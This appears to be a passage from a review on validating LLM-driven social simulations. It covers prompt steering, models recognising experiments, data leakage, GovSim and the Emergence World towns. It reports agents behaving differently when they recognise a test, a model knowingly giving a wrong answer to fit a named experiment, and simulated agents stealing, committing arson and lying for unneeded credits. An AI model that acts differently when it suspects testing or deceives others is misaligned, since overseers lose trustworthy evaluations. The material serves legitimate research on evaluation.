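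Lee and Seering have so far tested the method only on three hypothetical courses of events, not on an actual language-model simulation. The first passed through the expected phases and had a total distance of 0.049. The second stayed too flat and had a distance of 0.096. In the third, one speaker took over and the team's shared style collapsed, which gave a distance of 0.480. The score can therefore separate clear successes from clear failures, but how well it works on the messier output of real agents is unknown.

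A good next step would be to build the gates from 14 of the teams and test whether the fifteenth passes them. It might well fail, because four phases and three measures would make 12 gates, and if 95% of real teams passed each gate independently, only 54% would pass all 12. Distance from the average course also has the same flaw as *SocioVerse2*'s consistency score, because runs that vary too little can score better than the human teams.

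### Does matching the outcome reveal the mechanism?

Matching more patterns doesn't automatically show what produced them. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, the ICML position paper introduced earlier, distinguishes three possible mechanisms: the base model may retrieve something from its training, the agents may comply with the roles in their prompts, or the result may come from the agents' interaction. Different mixtures of the three can produce identical outcomes. The paper calls for an identification strategy, meaning explicit and testable assumptions that would let a researcher tell the mechanisms apart.

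GPT-4 predicts experimental effects well, even for some experiments from after its training cutoff. But whether the agents reach a result the way people do matters most when a researcher simulates a change that has no precedent. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that a simulation producing plausible behavior through the wrong mechanism may fail in such cases.

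Ecologists face the same objection. As crowded plants grow, some die and the survivors get larger, so the average weight rises along a characteristic line as density falls. A modeler can reproduce this line by programming in a formula that links density to weight. Gallagher and colleagues consider such a model of limited use for understanding the plants because it leaves out competition for light and water. Pattern-oriented modelers respond by looking for another pattern that would differ between the rival explanations. For example, competition between neighbors also spaces the surviving plants more evenly, which the formula alone would not do.

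The same reasoning applies to a simulated forum that turns hostile after moderators ban a popular member. If the hostility disappears when the agents can no longer see one another's posts, interaction was necessary for it. If it disappears when the agents have neutral personas, they were probably acting out their assigned roles. If it persists after each change on its own, retrieval becomes the most likely cause. A real forum may need both touchy members and visible replies before it turns hostile, so the researcher should also test the two changes together.

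### Testing rival mechanisms in a prompt

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, turned this kind of test into a procedure called RePair. They first adjust a simulation until it runs correctly and its outcome has room to rise or fall, without testing any of the mechanisms under study. They then write each mechanism as one sentence in the agents' profiles and register a prediction before testing it. They run the simulation with and without the sentence, with everything else unchanged, and repeat the comparison with different base models and wordings. Finally, they read the agents' records to check whether the proposed process took place.

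One of the four simulations models residential segregation. Its outcome is the difference between the rates at which White and Black households leave a neighborhood. An aversion to being in the minority widened this difference most consistently, and a preference for integration narrowed it most clearly. For 12 of the 23 sentences across all four simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the effect was entirely on the predicted side of zero. If none of the sentences had any effect, about one would meet this standard by chance.

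The procedure also exposed false explanations. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads, some sentences raised contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what their partners did, so contagion could not have caused the increase. In another, on how discussion makes groups more extreme, some sentences increased discussion without making opinions more extreme. Checking only final outcomes would have missed the first problem and would not have shown the cause of the second.

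Wording remains a serious difficulty. Different sentences expressing a dislike of inequality shifted the outcome in opposite directions, and a sentence's position in the profile could change its effect. In the simulation of contributions to a public good, 8 configurations were enough to find the strongest of five sentences every time. Judging all five correctly was harder, and samples of 40 configurations agreed with the full set of 268 only about 80% of the time, because some effects were close to zero.

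RePair shows what a mechanism does inside a simulation, so it can't establish which mechanism operates among people. Liu and colleagues say it can't replace human experiments or observations. To complete the pattern-oriented argument, a researcher would run the simulation with each of the competing sentences that work and compare the results with several real patterns, such as which households leave first, how fast the neighborhood changes and how much neighborhoods differ.

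Even then, the rival versions are less cleanly separated than those of a rule-based model. Deleting competition for light from BEFORE removes that mechanism entirely. But if modelers delete a prompt sentence saying that a household dislikes being in the minority, the base model may still act as if the household does, because its training text describes people who do. The modelers are then comparing a stronger version of the mechanism with one of unknown strength. If both versions give the same results, the mechanism may not matter, or the sentence may have added nothing to what the model was already doing.

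For a sharper contrast, the researcher can replace the language model itself. A threshold rule, a random choice and the base model can each make the same decision, and the researcher can compare all three with the same patterns. If the threshold rule matches every pattern the language model matches, those patterns give no evidence that the language model adds anything. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues got a similar result when their coin-flippers came closer to the human distribution than the agents did. If only the language model matches the tails, the timing and the response to a change, something in it improves the predictions, though the researcher may not be able to say what.

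That would be enough for some purposes. A platform choosing between two ranking rules could test its simulation on several earlier rule changes made after the base model's training cutoff. If the simulation predicted their effects well, the platform could rely on it for similar changes. Past accuracy is a much weaker guarantee for a rule unlike any tried before, so a small trial with real users would be safer.

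## Do the agents recognize the experiment or remember its result?

A simulation that correctly predicts the effects of past rule changes shows little if its base model learned those effects from its training data. Rule-based agents don't have this problem. A counter in Schelling's segregation model has a color, a position and a threshold, and the program contains no information about segregation research, so the counter can't recognize a study or recall its result. Agent-based modelers therefore designed their checks to find bugs, artifacts and bad theories. These checks count a match with the expected result in the simulation's favor, but a base model that has memorized the result can produce the same match.

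Psychologists have more experience with this problem, because their participants wonder what an experiment is about. They call cues that reveal what the researcher expects "demand characteristics." Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis, reported in 1959 that the effect he was looking for appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Psychologists now use cover stories and ask participants afterward what they thought the study was testing. Researchers can do both with language models. They can also rerun the same agent without the cue and with no memory of the first attempt, which nobody can do with a person.

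Agents can produce the expected result through recall, recognition of the experiment, or steering. If they contribute less to a shared fund each round, the base model may be recalling that contributions usually fall. The agents may instead have recognized the experiment and be acting as its theory predicts, or the designer may have steered them by writing the decline into the prompt.

### Can a model name the study?

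*The PIMMUR Principles* is the largest attempt to measure these failures. PIMMUR is an acronym for the paper's six proposed requirements for simulations of human society. Earlier versions covered 42 and then 39 papers. The figures here come from the version of September 11, 2026, which audits 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

| Principle | Requirement | Simulations that met it |
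|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep a record from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the behavior under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the study is about | 37.7% |
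| Realism | The researcher compares the results with human data | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six requirements. The first three are fairly easy to meet under the audit's rules. For example, giving agents different jobs is enough to meet Profile, even if the agents all behave alike. The percentages leave out simulations whose papers didn't provide enough information, so the true rates are probably lower.

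To test Unawareness, the team gave six language models a simulation's instructions and told the models to forget them. The team asked the models to infer the user's intention, say whether the design replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Three language models then judged whether each answer was right. On average, the six models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. A simulation failed if at least three of the six identified its purpose.

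The models identified 95% of bargaining games and 84% of conformity simulations, but only 25% of open-ended societies, where agents have no single task. Recognition may therefore be less of a problem in Smallville-style villages than in the compact games that social scientists prefer.

The 65.2% overestimates how often agents recognize a study unprompted, because the question reveals that the instructions have a hidden purpose and suggests that it may be a social experiment. People who never suspected anything during a study might also guess its purpose if asked this way. The six models are also from 2026, while many of the simulations ran on older ones, so a simulation run on GPT-3.5 can fail the test because GPT-5.6 recognizes it.

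The pilot review of 39 papers, which used older models, found a recognition rate of 50.8%. The PIMMUR paper concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve. That seems likely, but the two rates don't show it because the pilot covered different simulations. Running the old and new models on the same prompts would show whether newer models recognize experiments more often.

For Minimal-Control, the team gave the same six models each simulation's prompt and goal, and asked whether the prompt steered agents toward that goal. The models flagged 50.6% of prompts on average, but GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The team also compared the models' judgments with human judgments on 33 simulations. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3. The models tended to count personality traits as steering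 when the human judges did not.

Some flagged prompts are also legitimate. The models flagged 79% of simulations of hidden-role games such as Werewolf, whose rules require some players to deceive the rest. Telling those players to lie would be steering only if the researcher then reported that the agents had learned to lie on their own.

### Five simulations, redesigned

A direct test for steering is to delete the suspect sentence and rerun the simulation. The PIMMUR team did this with two published simulations and redesigned three others more thoroughly.

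| Simulation | In the original prompt | Redesign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | An instruction to show confirmation bias | Instruction removed | Agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Telephone game | An instruction to be as accurate as possible | Instruction removed | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Social balance | Labels for who likes whom | Personalities, conversations and opinions in free text | Balanced trios fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
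| Herding | A list of other agents' answers | A conversation with the other agents | Agents switched answers less often |
| Network growth | Everyone's number of friends | Personalities and conversations, but no friend counts | No significant change |

The fake-news result is the clearest. Two of 30 agents received a false story at the start, and all 30 discussed it for 20 rounds. The original prompt included the sentence "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency." Removing that sentence lowered the final share of believers by 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). The drop was still 16.1 points when the team reworded the prompts. Agents that received the instruction repeated it in their reasoning, while agents without it often wrote that they needed independent verification.

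The steering instruction caused much, but not all, of the original result. Without it, about 10 of the 30 agents still believed the story at the end. The evidence is a little weaker than the interval suggests, because the 18 runs of each version used only six news stories, and the reported p-value (0.011) doesn't match the reported test statistic.

In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. Removing the instruction to be accurate made the meaning drift faster, as expected. The team also reports no significant difference between agents with no such instruction and agents told to be as *inaccurate* as possible. This is weak evidence that the two groups behave alike, since a nonsignificant result can hide a large difference. It's also debatable whether the original instruction counts as steering. People playing the game usually try to repeat what they heard, so a designer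 could reasonably include that aim in the rules.

The herding simulation used 2,152 multiple-choice questions. The original prompt listed eight other agents' answers, while the redesign required the agent to infer the others' views from a conversation. The odds that the agent switched to their answer were about 1.5 times higher in the original version. The team says the list made the experiment easy to recognize. But a list of eight identical answers is also a much clearer signal than a few turns of conversation, so even an agent with no knowledge of herding might react more strongly to the list.

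The network simulation added 300 agents one by one and let each befriend up to three existing agents. In the original, newcomers could see how many friends everyone had, and a few agents became very popular. In the redesign, newcomers talked to everyone and chose friends based on their impressions. The distribution of friends was still compatible with a power law, the highly uneven pattern that many real networks approximately follow. An earlier version of the paper reported that the redesign improved the fit, but the September version finds the two fits statistically indistinguishable. The original explanation for the pattern may not hold in the redesign, because agents that can't see popularity can't be choosing friends for it.

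Comparing the five redesigns with the originals shows which results depend on the design, but not whether the new versions are closer to human behavior. A researcher would need human data to judge that. For example, the share of people who would believe those news stories might be a third or a half.

### What drove the social-balance result?

The social-balance simulation is the PIMMUR team's main evidence that recognition changes behavior. It tests Fritz Heider's 1946 theory, in which a trio is balanced if all three people like one another or if two friends share an enemy. In a later version, three mutual enemies are also balanced. An unbalanced trio, such as one person with two friends who hate each other, should tend to change.

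The original prompt told an agent how it felt about Individual *j*, how *j* felt about Individual *k*, and how the agent felt about *k*, then asked whether the agent's new opinion of *j* would be positive or negative. Anyone who had studied balance theory would recognize this setup. With Llama 3 70B, 60.7% of trios ended up balanced over 640 runs, ten from each of the 64 possible starting patterns. In the redesign, agents had personalities, talked in a group, and described their opinions in their own words. A program then classified each description as positive or negative, and only 34.4% of trios were balanced.

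The redesign changed the agents, their information and how the researchers measured the outcome, so they tried to separate the effects of these changes. Enforcing Interaction alone made almost no difference. Profile was associated with a drop of 14 points and Unawareness with a drop of 26.

The last figure, 26 points, is hard to interpret because it is also the size of the whole drop, and the paper describes the versions as "incremental." Unawareness accounts for only the last 12 points if the team added the changes one after another, but it could account for all 26 if the team tested each change on its own.

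Enforcing Unawareness also removed the label identifying *j* and *k* as enemies, so agents had to infer the hostility from conversation. An agent that missed it couldn't take sides, whether or not it knew Heider's theory.

The agents' written reasoning is better evidence for recognition. With the original prompt, agents often cited Heider's theory when deciding how to treat one another. In the redesigned version, an agent with two friends who were enemies had the information it needed to balance the trio, but it typically commented on the conflict and stayed friends with both. The paper doesn't count how often either happened, and staying on good terms with everyone could also be assistant-like behavior. Still, the simplest explanation is that knowledge of the theory produced some of the balance seen with the original prompt.

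A cleaner experiment would keep the labels and hide only the theory. For example, the designer could present the same relationships as alliances between three shipping companies and ask an open question about next year's contracts. Another version could keep the original wording and add that the researcher expects unbalanced trios. If balance then fell, the agents would be responding to the researcher's expectations.

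### Naming a study and acting on it

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the link between recognition and behavior more directly by running classic psychology experiments with and without their names. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people say which of several lines, clearly different in length, matches a reference line. Before they answer, several actors all give the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about 37% of the time.

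In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer first. In half the prompts, Bose told the agent it was taking part in a replication of the Asch experiment, and in the others he described a routine group task. Bose also varied the content, using either the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent conformed, with 120 trials in each cell.

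| Base model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

Naming the experiment made a very large difference for gpt-oss-120B. The model wrote the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway, so it evidently hadn't misjudged the lines.

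In the first column of results, where the task was unnamed, none of the three models conformed. The line task is one of the most famous in psychology, and a model that knows the Asch experiment by name could probably have identified it without the name. Bose didn't ask the models what the unnamed task was, so they may have failed to recognize it. If they did recognize it, recognition alone wasn't enough to change what they did.

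The name may also have worked as an instruction. Mentioning a "conformity experiment" in the prompt comes close to telling the model to conform, so the 83.3% may measure steering as much as recognition. Wrongly calling an ordinary estimation task an Asch experiment would help separate the two, because a model that conforms there is following the name. Bose's design allows for this test, but Bose hasn't run it.

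Other effects behaved differently. Anchoring is the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates toward it. Naming the effect made no difference to gpt-oss-120B, which ignored the arbitrary number when estimating real quantities it knew and followed it almost completely when estimating invented ones. This result is a reason for caution when disguising experiments. An invented quantity hides the textbook example, but it also leaves the model with only the arbitrary number to go on, so using that number may be sensible.

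Agents also often fail to reproduce published effects, which they shouldn't do if they were simply repeating results they remembered. *Bias Cascade* had groups of agents repeat human experiments and recorded the direction of each effect. Allowing players to punish one another raised contributions to a public good in 90% of comparisons, as it does among people, and never lowered them. But making players' wealth visible had the human effect in only 30% of comparisons and the opposite effect in 52.5%. Recall could still explain the successes, since the punishment experiment is very well known, but the agents may also have contributed just to avoid being fined.

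A model's ability to name a study is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not enough to dismiss the result. Researchers have to measure the effect of recognition separately for each base model and behavior.

### The naming-game dispute

In the naming game described earlier, agents meet in pairs, earn points for choosing the same letter, and gradually settle on one. Barrie and Törnberg say that this result is "observationally equivalent" to data leakage. They mean that the agents would behave the same way whether they formed the convention through interaction or reproduced what they know about such games, so we can't tell which happened by watching a convention form.

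Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on a single choice. Barrie and Törnberg used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers and checked its grades by hand.

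The team that ran the original experiment responded about a month later in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They point out that the prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group. When they asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. The models' predictions of convergence were therefore about a pair. A pair can agree by sticking with its first success, but a group in which every pair did this would end up with many local agreements and no general one.

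Suppose every agent keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch. When an agent that chose M meets one that chose Q, the first will choose Q next time and the second will choose M. Neither a match nor a mismatch changes the number of agents favoring each letter, so a group that starts with 12 agents on each letter will stay evenly split forever. The real agents almost always followed this rule, and one letter could win only because they sometimes broke it. The models' knowledge of good play was therefore not enough to produce the consensus.

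Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite results that memorization of the experiment's outcome can't easily explain. The literature contains no prediction of whether Q or M should win. A small group of agents that always chose the losing letter could overturn an established convention, although the standard advice would be to keep choosing the winning letter. In some groups running on Llama 3.1, the agents switched from one letter to the other without any such minority.

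This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were recalling a known result, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that the model learned its habits of repeating and switching from texts about coordination games. In that case, the agents would still reach consensus by interacting, but their habits would come from the literature. That matters if the simulation is used as evidence about how people form conventions, because most people haven't studied game theory. Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students are more likely than other people to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

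Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that other games are more vulnerable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. When the researchers tried this game informally in early 2024, most models' explanations cited the published research as the basis for their choices.

### What evidence would decide it?

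Both explanations predict agreement in the original naming game, so running it more times won't settle the dispute. Researchers need to test conditions where the explanations predict different outcomes.

For example, suppose players in an ultimatum game divide 100 points, and published studies report that people usually reject offers below 30 (these numbers are invented). If the rules change so that a player who rejects an offer receives 40 points, an agent that responds to the payoffs should reject anything below 40, but one that repeats the published result will still accept 30.

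*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a test like this on twelve models, using a fixed series of offers so that the results don't depend on what other agents propose. Only one model set its cutoff at the value implied by the new payoffs. Two moved their cutoff part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear cutoff. Another had a cutoff only after the payoffs changed, and it matched the human value instead of the one the new payoffs implied. That model seems to have recalled the human result. Most of the others didn't follow the incentives either, but they didn't all reproduce the human result, so recall wasn't the only problem.

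Researchers could also control what the model has learned. The PIMMUR team suggests running the agents on models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training text stops around 1930. Such a model can't remember Heider's theory or the naming game. If its agents still balanced their friendships, they couldn't be recalling Heider's theory. A failure to balance them would be harder to interpret, because these models are small and might not follow the conversation well enough.

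Barrie and Törnberg mention two ways of looking for recognition in the model itself. The first is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Low perplexity can reveal that the model has seen a passage before, but it may miss a famous game described in new words. The second is sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. A researcher could look for a component that responds to descriptions of coordination games, switch it off during the simulation, and see whether the agents still converge. The researcher would need to switch it off because finding the component would show only that the model recognizes the game, which its answers already suggest.

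### Checks for an ordinary simulation

Most researchers won't train a historical model or take one apart, but they can add several cheaper checks.

A recognition probe should use the same base model and the same full prompt as the agents, including the memory of earlier rounds. The researcher should start with an open question, such as "What is happening here?", and ask about experiments only afterward. The researcher should also run the probe on control prompts from tasks that aren't experiments. If the model reports a hidden social experiment in 40% of those, a 65% rate on real simulations is much weaker evidence of recognition. The probe should be repeated with every new base model. The PIMMUR team discarded prompts for its redesigns if GPT-4o could infer the theory behind them, but a newer model might infer it from the prompts that remained.

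To test for steering, the researcher can list every sentence in the prompt that tells agents how to behave, then rerun the simulation once with each sentence removed and once with it replaced by its opposite. The fake-news study shows how informative this can be. Sentences the simulation can't run without, such as the rules of a game, should stay. If the result depends on any other sentence, the researcher should report that result as the effect of an instruction.

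For a disguised scenario, the best design tests every combination of disguise and name, as Bose did, and adds the unusual settings suggested earlier for docking. Without all the combinations, a researcher who sees the effect disappear can't tell whether the agents stopped recognizing the experiment or the new story changed the problem.

Agents cannot remember human results that date from after the model's training cutoff, but they may still recognize the type of experiment and produce its usual result. New studies with surprising results are therefore the most useful.

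### Predicting before the human data exist

The strictest version of this check is to publish the simulation's prediction before anyone has run the human experiment. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, propose a method aimed at this. They first adjust their agents until the agents reproduce published experiments, then use the same agents to predict the results of new ones.

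In the first experiment, on punishing selfishness, one player kept all of a $10 stake instead of sharing it, and an observer could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to the observer. People trust observers who punished, and those observers return more. With GPT-4o and a minimal prompt, every agent punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Adding personas produced some variety in their choices. Adding a step in which agents considered what others were thinking led them to send 22% more money to observers who had punished.

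The second experiment was a public-goods game in which players could gossip about one another and, in one condition, vote to exclude someone. The agents from the first experiment reproduced three of six human patterns. Cross and colleagues then added a step in which they told the agents to think strategically about their long-term earnings, and the agents reproduced five of the six. A step about emotions made the match worse, so the researchers left it out.

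They then made a new prediction for each experiment and included the strategic step only for the second. When observers knew that nobody would find out whether they had punished, the share who punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. When players in the game with gossip and exclusion could talk before each round, average contributions rose from 35.76 to 38.17 points.

Cross and colleagues didn't test either prediction on people. They say doing so would be the most immediate way to strengthen the work. Until someone does, the paper shows only that the agents can reproduce published findings after some adjustment and can produce plausible numbers for new conditions.

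Even a successful test would leave recall as a possible explanation, because the predictions weren't very surprising. Cross and colleagues note that the first agrees with earlier research on how people behave when watched, and that the second extends Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that set their own rules. GPT-4o could have learned both patterns from that literature. The size of the effects would be a harder test than their direction. If punishment among people fell by about 16 points in private, rather than by 3 or 40, the simulation would have predicted something that the earlier research doesn't obviously provide.

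Cross and colleagues acknowledge that writing the prompts by hand also gave them freedom to adjust the results. They added a step telling agents to think about their long-term earnings because the agents hadn't been strategic enough, and this instruction naturally makes agents behave more strategically. Another prompt asks agents to describe their approach to "trust and fairness in economic decisions," which comes close to revealing the subject of the study.

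A stronger test would fix the prompts, the base model and the analysis in advance, and record a direct forecast as well as the simulation's prediction. To get the direct forecast, the researcher describes the planned experiment to the same base model and asks how it will turn out, without simulating any agents. Language models are good at such forecasts, as GPT-4's results on 70 experiments showed. If the two predictions agree, the human data can't show that simulating the interaction added anything. Researchers should first run the experiments where the predictions disagree, because those are the informative ones.

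## What counts as valid when the simulation is used to test AI?

When a simulation tests how AI agents treat one another, the simulated agents don't have to resemble people. In a test of how Claude agents share a budget, for example, each simulated agent is a sample of the Claude agents the researcher wants to study. The test is useful only if both the agents and their situation match real use.

### Which failures are still failures?

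With AI agents as the target, most of the seven failures are faults only under certain conditions.

| Failure | Not a fault if | Still a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | The deployed agents share a base model and similar prompts | They come from different companies or serve different owners |
| Assistant-like conduct | The deployed agents had the same training | The simulation's personas suppress or exaggerate it |
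| Recall | The agents would remember the same text in real work | The simulation is closer to a textbook than the work is |
| Surface-form sensitivity | The test samples the wordings that real users write | One wording stands for all of them |
| Steering | Operators give deployed agents the same instruction | Only the simulation contains it |
| Dependence on the base model | The claim names the version | The claim is about AI agents in general |
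| Experiment recognition | Agents suspect a test just as often in real use | They behave differently because they suspect one |

A company may run a thousand copies of one agent with nearly the same prompt. If the copies all try to buy the same product at once, their similarity is a real hazard. A researcher who gave them varied personas to make them more like people would hide that hazard.

A test that agents recognize is still nearly always flawed, because its purpose is to predict what they do when nobody is testing them.

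### What has to match

The base model should be the exact version that people will deploy, with the same settings. Tools and memory matter too. An agent that can only say it would delete a file may act differently from one that can delete it, and an agent with three weeks of memories may act differently from one with none. Incentives are harder to match, because many simulations award points, while a deployed agent usually has an operator who wants a task done.

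The other agents should also be realistic. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that the agents in GovSim, the fishing game described earlier, all have the same role and the same right to take fish. Agents in a company may well have unequal powers.

If people will be present where the AI is used, the simulation needs real people or good imitations. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues of AI agents that serve shop customers. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The agents appeared worse at hard tasks and better at moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with real people. The simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite. All seven failures are therefore still faults in the simulated people used to test AI.

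### GovSim and its later versions

*Cooperate or Collapse*, the 2024 paper that introduced GovSim, tested 15 language models on three versions of the same problem, in which five agents shared a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. The arithmetic was the same in all three, and each model played each version five times.

The resource lasted all 12 months in 53.3% of runs with GPT-4o, 46.7% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4-turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 6.7% with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with the other eight models, which included GPT-3.5 and both sizes of Llama 3. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

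GPT-4o's 53.3% is 8 successes in 15 runs. In the rerun by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o preserved the lake every time. If it also did so in all five original fishing runs, it succeeded in only 3 of the other 10. The average over the three stories would then be a poor measure of its performance in any one of them.

Curvo and colleagues found an even larger effect when they replaced the fishing game with one they describe as mathematically equivalent, in which housemates must clear away trash. Of the eight models that had emptied the lake, five kept the house livable for 12 months in every run. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. A company can't assume that either version predicts whether its own agents will share computing time.

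The order of events also matters. Agents in GovSim make their first catch before they can talk, which Curvo and colleagues think is the main reason many groups collapsed within two months. Deployed agents that can talk first might do better, so a low score may partly reflect the simulation's rules.

Mixed groups show why the other agents have to match. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent preserved the lake in every run. When two of the five were GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three, the lake collapsed in the first month. Groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents never failed, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

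*Cooperate or Collapse* also tested a group's resilience by adding a selfish newcomer to four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but this is a difference of only three runs and could be chance. The average total catch fell from 66.0 to 34.8, which is stronger evidence that the newcomer harmed the group.

Some later versions let agents change the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a fishery can propose rules and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance that the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed everyone. A test run only with plentiful fish would therefore have been a poor guide to how self-government performs in a shortage.

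### Five towns, one published run each

Much longer simulations raise the question of how many runs a comparison needs. Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in their base models. Agents could vote, write blogs, punch one another, steal and burn down buildings. They lost energy constantly, needed credits to restore it, and died if it ran out.

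| Base model | Crimes | Survivors | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Stable after 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crime still rising after 15 days |
| All four models mixed | 352 | 3 | Crime leveled off when seven agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All dead after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | All dead within 7 days |

The crime totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's ten agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. Grok's agents committed 183 in about four days, a rate at least as high.

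Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" and that the overall outcomes were consistent, but it doesn't give the number of runs. The published figures come from one run per town, which the company chose as representative, so each comparison in the table is between one run and another. The ten agents in a town aren't ten independent observations, because one agent's arson affects everyone.

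Suppose "several" means three, and all three Claude towns survived while all three Grok towns died. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six towns die, and two of them divide the towns perfectly by model, so chance would produce this split one time in ten. With four runs of each model, it would happen one time in 35. The contrast between Claude and Grok is stark enough to be probably real in this environment, but the number of crimes in any town is much less certain.

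The mixed town supports weaker conclusions. Emergence AI says that Claude agents were peaceful on their own but took up theft and intimidation when they lived among other models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the project, reports that the two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news report, a Claude agent stole twice from an arsonist who had burned its home. That looks more like retaliation than behavior learned from other models, and a Claude agent might have done the same in the all-Claude town if anyone there had burned its home.

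Akkil and colleagues also argue that crime followed the base model and not the agent's role. But of the mixed town's three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 crimes, Mira 102 and Anchor 3. Each role in that town had only one model, so the run can't separate the effects of model and role. The paper reports 237 crimes in the town, while the company's account reports 352, and neither source explains the difference.

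The prompts contained some steering. They told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict." They told every agent that punching and intimidating others could restore its influence, while also warning that violence was criminal. All the towns had these prompts, so steering alone can't explain why the towns differed, but it may explain why there was so much violence. Some models may also act out a role more readily than others. The prompts also told each agent which model it ran on, which could encourage it to match that model's reputation.

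Relying on a single measure of safety would also have been a mistake. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible lies, then checked the flags against the town's records. They confirmed 18 lies in the Claude town, more than in any other, mostly by agents that begged for credits they didn't need. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of 28 flags. They make no statistical claims about which model is best, and the evidence wouldn't support any.

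### Borrowing the older methods on purpose

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) draws much more on agent-based modeling. It simulates the institutions that build, test, fund and regulate AI. Language models again act as stand-ins, this time for organizations: six AI companies, four kinds of funder and a regulator. Consumers and the media follow fixed rules.

The study examines what happens when the designers of a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, keep its questions secret. In the simulation, secrecy brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and moved them further from it on the other three.

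Dave and colleagues organize their checks by Sargent's framework, which covers data, concept, program and output. Nobody can observe a world in which every benchmark is secret, so they rule out a direct comparison with real outcomes. That leaves exploring the simulation's behavior and comparing it with other models. They require the simulation to get the direction and order of effects right, but not necessarily their size.

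For statistics they use a standard method from the simulation specialist Averill Law, which treats each complete run as one observation. They give the public and secret conditions the same random seeds, so that both face the same early accidents, and analyze the difference *D* within each pair. If *s* is the standard deviation of *D* over *n* pairs, the 95% confidence interval is

average *D* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*,

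where *t* depends on *n*. The margin is about 2.5*s* with 3 pairs, 0.7*s* with 10 and 0.3*s* with 50. Dave and colleagues had 50 runs per condition with rule-based agents, 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 3 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They therefore use the smaller samples only to check directions.

A control condition kept the secret benchmarks' delayed reporting but left the scoring unchanged. In that condition, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of the Sonnet runs, about what chance would produce. With full secrecy, the gaps for the three exceptions widened in all ten runs.

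The main effects had the same order with all three language models. This is reassuring, but two of the three come from Anthropic, and Dave and colleagues list Gemini, Llama and Qwen as models still to test. Some other results varied by model; for example, companies played by Opus spent less on safety than those played by the other two.

Rule-based agents gave the same direction as Sonnet on 12 of 13 benchmarks, which suggests that the language models contributed little to this result. A score in the simulation is a weighted sum of a model's abilities, and secrecy changes the weights. If **c** lists the abilities, the score changes by

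**c** · (**w**_secret − **w**_public).

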